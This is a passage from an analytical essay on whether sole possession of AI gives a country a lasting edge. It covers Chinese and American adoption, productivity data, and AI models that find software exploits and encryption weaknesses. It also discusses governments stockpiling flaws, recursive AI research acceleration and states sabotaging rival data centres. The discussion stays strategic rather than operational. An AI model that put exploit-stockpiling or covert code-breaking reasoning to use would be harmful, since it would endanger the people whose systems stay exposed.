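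That second measure, a count of universities that publish at AI conferences, would leave out the school that trained one of Ding's own examples. Yuan Wenkai graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and now manages automation at a logistics warehouse, and Ding describes him as the kind of person on whom adoption depends. China's education ministry approved an undergraduate degree in AI in 2018, and more than 500 universities were teaching it by 2024. A white paper by Baidu and Zhejiang University acknowledged that some of them lack the computers and data to give students much practice.

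*China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) gives further evidence from earlier technologies. More than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate, and China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Large state-owned companies hesitated to put their data in the cloud for security reasons. Censorship rules are also hard to reconcile with a chatbot that can write about anything. These are plausible obstacles, but much of the evidence dates from 2013 to 2020, before Chinese companies released cheap and capable language models that a firm can run on its own computers.

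Some newer figures favour China. Its official count of generative AI users rose from 249 million to 602 million during 2025, or from about 18 to 43 per cent of the population. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of American adults using generative AI rose by ten points in the year to August 2025. If both figures are roughly right, China was adopting chatbots much faster, though from a lower starting point. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which relied on McKinsey's survey of companies, reported that 75 per cent of organisations in Greater China used AI, up 27 points in a year, compared with 82 per cent in North America.

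The evidence that China is ahead is strongest in manufacturing. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and use no machine learning, but they require engineers who can reorganise a production line, the skill Ding thought China lacked. China's industry ministry says that over 30 per cent of the country's larger manufacturers used AI in 2025, though it has an incentive to report a high figure.

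Token counts from mid-2025 do not suggest that Chinese businesses had moved ahead of American ones in using AI. China's National Data Administration reported that the country was processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day by June, about 300 times as many as in early 2024. Google alone was processing about 33 trillion a day at the time, for users around the world. Token counts are a crude measure, since a search summary that nobody reads adds as much as a useful paragraph.

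Ding's claim that China trails the United States in adoption therefore still looks right for cloud services and office software, where his evidence was always strongest, but wrong for factories. Adoption among ordinary people is too similar in the two countries to say which is ahead, though it has recently been growing faster in China. On Microsoft's figures, which are probably too low, China resembles other middle-income countries such as Turkey (17.4 per cent) and Kazakhstan (15.9 per cent), as we would expect from Ding's point about income.

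### What governments are doing about it

When Ding gave his interview, he thought Chinese leaders were too preoccupied with breakthroughs. In August 2025 the government announced AI Plus, a plan that is mostly about putting AI to use. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The plan does not define the rate precisely, so a new phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never used the assistant.

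The AI+Manufacturing package, issued in January 2026 by the industry ministry and seven other departments, sets more specific targets for 2027, including putting three to five general-purpose models to work throughout manufacturing, building 100 high-quality industrial data sets, promoting 500 typical uses and creating 1,000 industrial AI agents. The data sets may be the most useful part, because many small factories could use one but none could afford to make it. The other targets reward officials for starting projects, whether or not the projects save anyone money. Another reason for caution, according to Ding, is that AI changes quickly. A plan from a few years ago would have concentrated on recognising images, and local officials and businesses are usually better placed than a central ministry to notice such a shift.

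The best-known American programme promotes adoption in other countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete AI systems, with groups of companies offering chips, data systems, models, security and applications together. This could earn American companies money and make other countries less likely to choose Chinese systems. But it does not directly help small American firms use AI, and because users keep most of the value of a general-purpose technology, much of the benefit would go to the foreign buyers. Those buyers also have to consider that Washington's order in June 2026 cut off their access to Claude Fable 5 overnight.

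Singapore subsidises AI adoption by firms and workers. Under its 2026 budget, firms can deduct four times their AI spending from their taxable income, on up to 50,000 Singapore dollars of spending a year. People who take certain AI courses get six months' free use of advanced AI tools. These subsidies suit Singapore, where people already use chatbots but small firms have been slow to adopt AI.

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its state schools began teaching the subject at every level in 2025. It is unclear how much these policies raised adoption. The country is rich, almost everyone is online, and most residents are foreigners of working age, many of whom moved there for a job. A larger country could copy the school curriculum but not those conditions.

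### Productivity

American output per hour grew by more than 2 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, compared with an average of about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but so may heavy investment and the reorganisation of businesses after the pandemic. According to Microsoft, a much larger share of people use AI in France than in the United States, yet French productivity has grown far more slowly since 2019. This suggests that chatbot use is not yet the main influence on national productivity.

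Surveys also show little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, but the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. Both studies mostly cover the years before AI agents could finish a day's work on their own, so the effect may be larger now.

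A modest productivity gain from AI would be hard to see in national figures. If a third of workers used AI, saved 5 per cent of their time and used all of that time to produce more, output per hour would rise by about 1.7 per cent. Over three years that is less than 0.6 percentage points a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons.

The countries that adopt AI most thoroughly might look less productive at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training and new ways of working. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly miss the value of the skills and methods the firm gains, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. A Danish manufacturer that spends 2026 rebuilding its production around AI could seem less productive that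 year than a Polish one that has changed nothing.

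## When would sole possession still be decisive?

Ding's theory is based on technologies that took decades to raise productivity. A defender of secrecy could accept this history but object that some uses of AI bring benefits within days. For example, a spy agency that learns to read a rival's messages can use them right away, without the slow rebuilding that factories needed.

How long a leader has a technology in use before its rival does depends on the lag and on how quickly each country puts the technology to work:

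time ahead in use = lag + (rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time).

Suppose a rival gets a technology six months after the leader but takes a fifth less time to adopt it. If adoption takes the leader ten years, it takes the rival eight, and the rival finishes 18 months ahead. If adoption takes the leader one month, the rival saves only about six days, and the leader keeps nearly all of its six-month lead. A short lead can therefore matter a great deal for a capability that needs little adoption, provided the leader can gain something lasting before the lead ends.

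### A head start in hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic briefly had something close to sole possession of such a capability. Its Claude Mythos Preview model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

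Mythos had a clearer lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than early results suggested. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, against three for Mythos Preview. Those results came from an early version of Mythos. When AISI tested a newer one, it succeeded in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 managed three. The newer version also became the first model to complete a second network, which GPT-5.5 could not do.

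Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. On these central estimates, Anthropic led its closest American rival by about four months of normal progress.

Most of those tests measured the ability to exploit flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

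In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, six months after Glasswing began, and it matched the slightly stronger Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. Other tests might give a longer lag, but six months is a reasonable estimate of how long defenders had before a Chinese company could offer a similar model.

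Six months was probably not enough. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May, according to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had fixed 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and a fix took two weeks on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Once a fix was released, users still had to install it.

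Even here, much of the benefit depended on adoption. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said they still needed skilled people to direct the models and check the results. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need advanced tools. It gave access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries in June, and moved to three tiers of access in October. In September, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

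A government that wanted to attack could gain more from a short lead. It could save the software flaws it found, or break into foreign networks and leave hidden ways back in. Those gains might last long after rivals had equally good models. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7 per cent of them within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), using public records of a larger set, put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, half of a stockpile would still be secret after about 12 years on the first estimate, and after three or four on the second.

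The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years. Then somebody stole the code it used to exploit the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published that code in April 2017. The next month, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and hit computers in some 150 countries. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many users had not installed it.

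Both estimates predate AI that can search a whole program in hours. If two countries run similar models on the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and so will the software's owner. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Any government, including the American one, that had been saving one of those flaws for an attack lost it.

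A lead of four to eight months is more useful to a country that plans to attack than to one that wants to make its own computers safe. An attacker who wants to disable a rival's networks at the start of a war may need its secret to last only a few weeks. A defender needs much longer, because software makers usually get 90 days to fix a reported flaw before it becomes public, and users then take months more to install the fix.

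### Breaking codes

Code-breaking is probably the best case for sole possession. During the Second World War, British code-breakers at Bletchley Park read German messages encrypted on Enigma machines. A few thousand people did the work, and it needed no change in the wider economy. But it was useful only while the Germans did not know about it. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, mainly as a precaution, and the British could not read those messages for about ten months.

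Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be impossible to solve in a reasonable time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government, were withholding their methods, and described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers, are unaffected.

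Anthropic had been more open in the summer, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish both without putting anyone at risk.

The government had a harder choice in December. If it kept quiet, it might read foreign messages for years, but American banks and hospitals would stay exposed to anyone else who found the same weaknesses. It chose to warn people, at least in general terms. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum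 encryption. Foreign governments could read this advice too, and each one that follows it reduces the spying that the discovery might have allowed.

The warning also gave rivals a clue. A Chinese laboratory now knows that some widely used encryption has a mathematical weakness, that AI can find it, and that the post-quantum standards don't have it, so the laboratory can skip a good part of the search.

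Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests the methods will be hard to keep secret. If rivals work independently and each would need a year on average to make a discovery, the first finder can expect 12 months of sole possession with one rival, but only two months with six. GCHQ discovered public-key encryption first, but had sole possession for only a few years before academics found the methods too.

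The coincidence is limited evidence, however. The companies did not say that they had found the same weaknesses, and they withheld the dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether weeks or months separated the discoveries. They also have similar models, enormous amounts of computing power and staff drawn from the same small profession. A laboratory in Beijing may take longer to do what two San Francisco companies did in one season. If finding the weaknesses mainly requires a good enough model, the secret should last about as long as the lag between American and Chinese models, but it could last longer if finding them also took rare human insight.

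Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports caution about publishing attacks on systems in use but objects to slowing the research itself. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers with no such commercial interest share her view.

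The NSA seems to want more control than that. According to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, and a right to see important findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at its request. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Most testers have measured a lead of four to eight months, so two months is a quarter to a half of it.

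Soghoian (2026) considers the pause unwise in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and expects it to fail, because foreign companies will carry on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work. The two positions are partly compatible, because the government can restrict who sees a finished attack without stopping the search for new ones. Restricting access for a few months gives people time to change their encryption. If the search stops, a foreign laboratory could find the next attack first, and Americans would not know which systems to replace.

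A code-breaking secret has to last until the owner has read what it wants, or until its own side has changed its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have less money and older equipment, and some will surely take years. Even after a target changes its encryption, spies can benefit from messages they have already recorded, because the new encryption doesn't protect those. Many agencies record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a few months of sole possession could expose years of old diplomatic correspondence.

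### Research that speeds itself up

In the cases so far, the leader gains something before its rival catches up, but some writers argue that the rival might never catch up. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that urged the United States to lock down its AI laboratories. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make a decade of progress in a year or less. He argued that a country that reached that point even a few months early could gain an overwhelming military advantage. He warned that, with security as it was then, the key discoveries would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

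Some of the secrets he wanted to protect concerned reinforcement learning and other ways to get around the shortage of training text. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that he was right to expect such know-how to spread soon, but guards and background checks would not have stopped a competent rival from running its own experiments.

Researchers at Forethought, a British research organisation, have since worked out the argument more carefully. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether automated research could keep accelerating without more chips. The answer depends on a number r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. In a simple version, where AI does all the research and better software means proportionally more research, each doubling of software quality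 takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, each takes 19 per cent more, and the burst fades. Evidence from past research suggests to Eth and Davidson that r may well be above 1, but it comes from periods when people did the work.

A constant lag would also matter more if progress accelerated. A six-month lead means having software twice as good if quality doubles every six months, but eight times as good if it doubles every two months. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies. If AI and robots could build more AI and robots, growth might keep accelerating, and the leading country might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. At today's growth rates, a country one year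 behind the leader is a few per cent poorer. If output doubled every three months, that country would have a sixteenth of the leader's output.

Experiments could limit the acceleration, since they need chips and time. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster but the other 20 per cent is waiting for experiments, research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only five times faster. A country with more chips could shorten the wait, so limiting a rival's computing power might do more than secrecy to widen such a lead.

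Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they do not assume this ends in superintelligence. They argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks. A laboratory's models may therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics while its customers still struggle to use last year's model.

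This is a strong reply to the idea that one economy will outgrow the rest. Factories need land, permits, power lines and buyers, and a better model does not supply them quickly. The reply is weaker for hacking and code-breaking, where computers can check the answers and a small agency can use them immediately. If a laboratory's research did accelerate, its country would probably gain in those areas first.

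Public evidence does not yet show a national lead widening in this way. On AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models have not fallen further behind since 2025. AI capabilities have been improving faster, but much of that change could be due to AI companies spending far more on chips. These companies keep their best models and research methods private, so public tests might not show an early acceleration.

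If a software intelligence explosion happens, the leader would have to keep its secret for about as long as the burst of progress lasts. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden thought it about 60 per cent likely that such a burst would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten. A leader six months ahead could finish a four-month burst before its rival began, but if the burst lasted a year, the rival would start halfway through. The leader would also have to prevent any theft of its model weights throughout the burst, because a thief with enough chips could run the stolen AI researchers immediately.

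A rival that expected sole possession to be decisive would have strong reason to interfere. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage one another's AI projects rather than accept permanent inferiority, starting with cyberattacks on data centres. A government could hide its methods from such a rival, but it could hardly hide its data centres and power stations.

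### Weapons that armies can use at once

Armies also differ greatly in how easily they adopt technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the difference to how much an innovation costs and how far a force must reorganise to use it. High costs keep poorer countries from adopting an innovation, especially when it has no civilian market to bring prices down. The need to reorganise can stop even rich countries, because officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting resist the change.

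Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, but did not keep its lead. The air force controlled British naval aircraft for most of the next two decades, and Britain entered the Second World War with outdated planes on its carriers. The United States and Japan gained the advantage by reorganising their navies and learning to use carriers in groups as the main striking force of a fleet. Their advantage lasted because other navies found this reorganisation difficult to copy, even when they could see exactly what a carrier was.

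Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required less reorganisation, since an air force could drop an atomic bomb from a modified bomber. They are therefore the clearest case in which possession itself gave an advantage. Even so, the American monopoly lasted four years, which was long enough to build a stockpile but apparently not to settle the rivalry with the Soviet Union. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

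Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compares AI to the combustion engine, which armies put into many different machines, rather than to a single weapon. Because companies develop most AI for civilian customers, he expects military uses to spread quickly and give the first country to have them little advantage. The exceptions would be systems with no commercial equivalent, such as software to coordinate a large battle, because a rival could not buy them and might struggle to fit them into its own command structure.

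The Pentagon's experience fits his emphasis on reorganisation. It started Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, and had the first software in the field by December. It did not sign a contract to extend the system to thousands of users across five major commands until May 2024. Getting from a first trial to wide use took more than six years, many times longer than any recent estimate of the American lead over China.

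In Ukraine, cheap weapons have spread much faster. In 2024, Russian forces began using large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. Within about a year, Ukrainian manufacturers were making their own in quantity. Neither side could keep the idea secret, because the other could collect the wreckage.

Sole possession of an AI system would be decisive in war only if rivals could not buy or copy it and the leader's forces could use it with almost no adaptation. A small cyber unit can use a new system this way far more easily than an army of half a million. The system would also have to produce a lasting gain, for example by destroying a rival's missile controls in the first hours of a war. A government planning such an attack could not rehearse it on the real target without risking discovery, and would have to trust that a weapon nobody had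 used before would work the first time.
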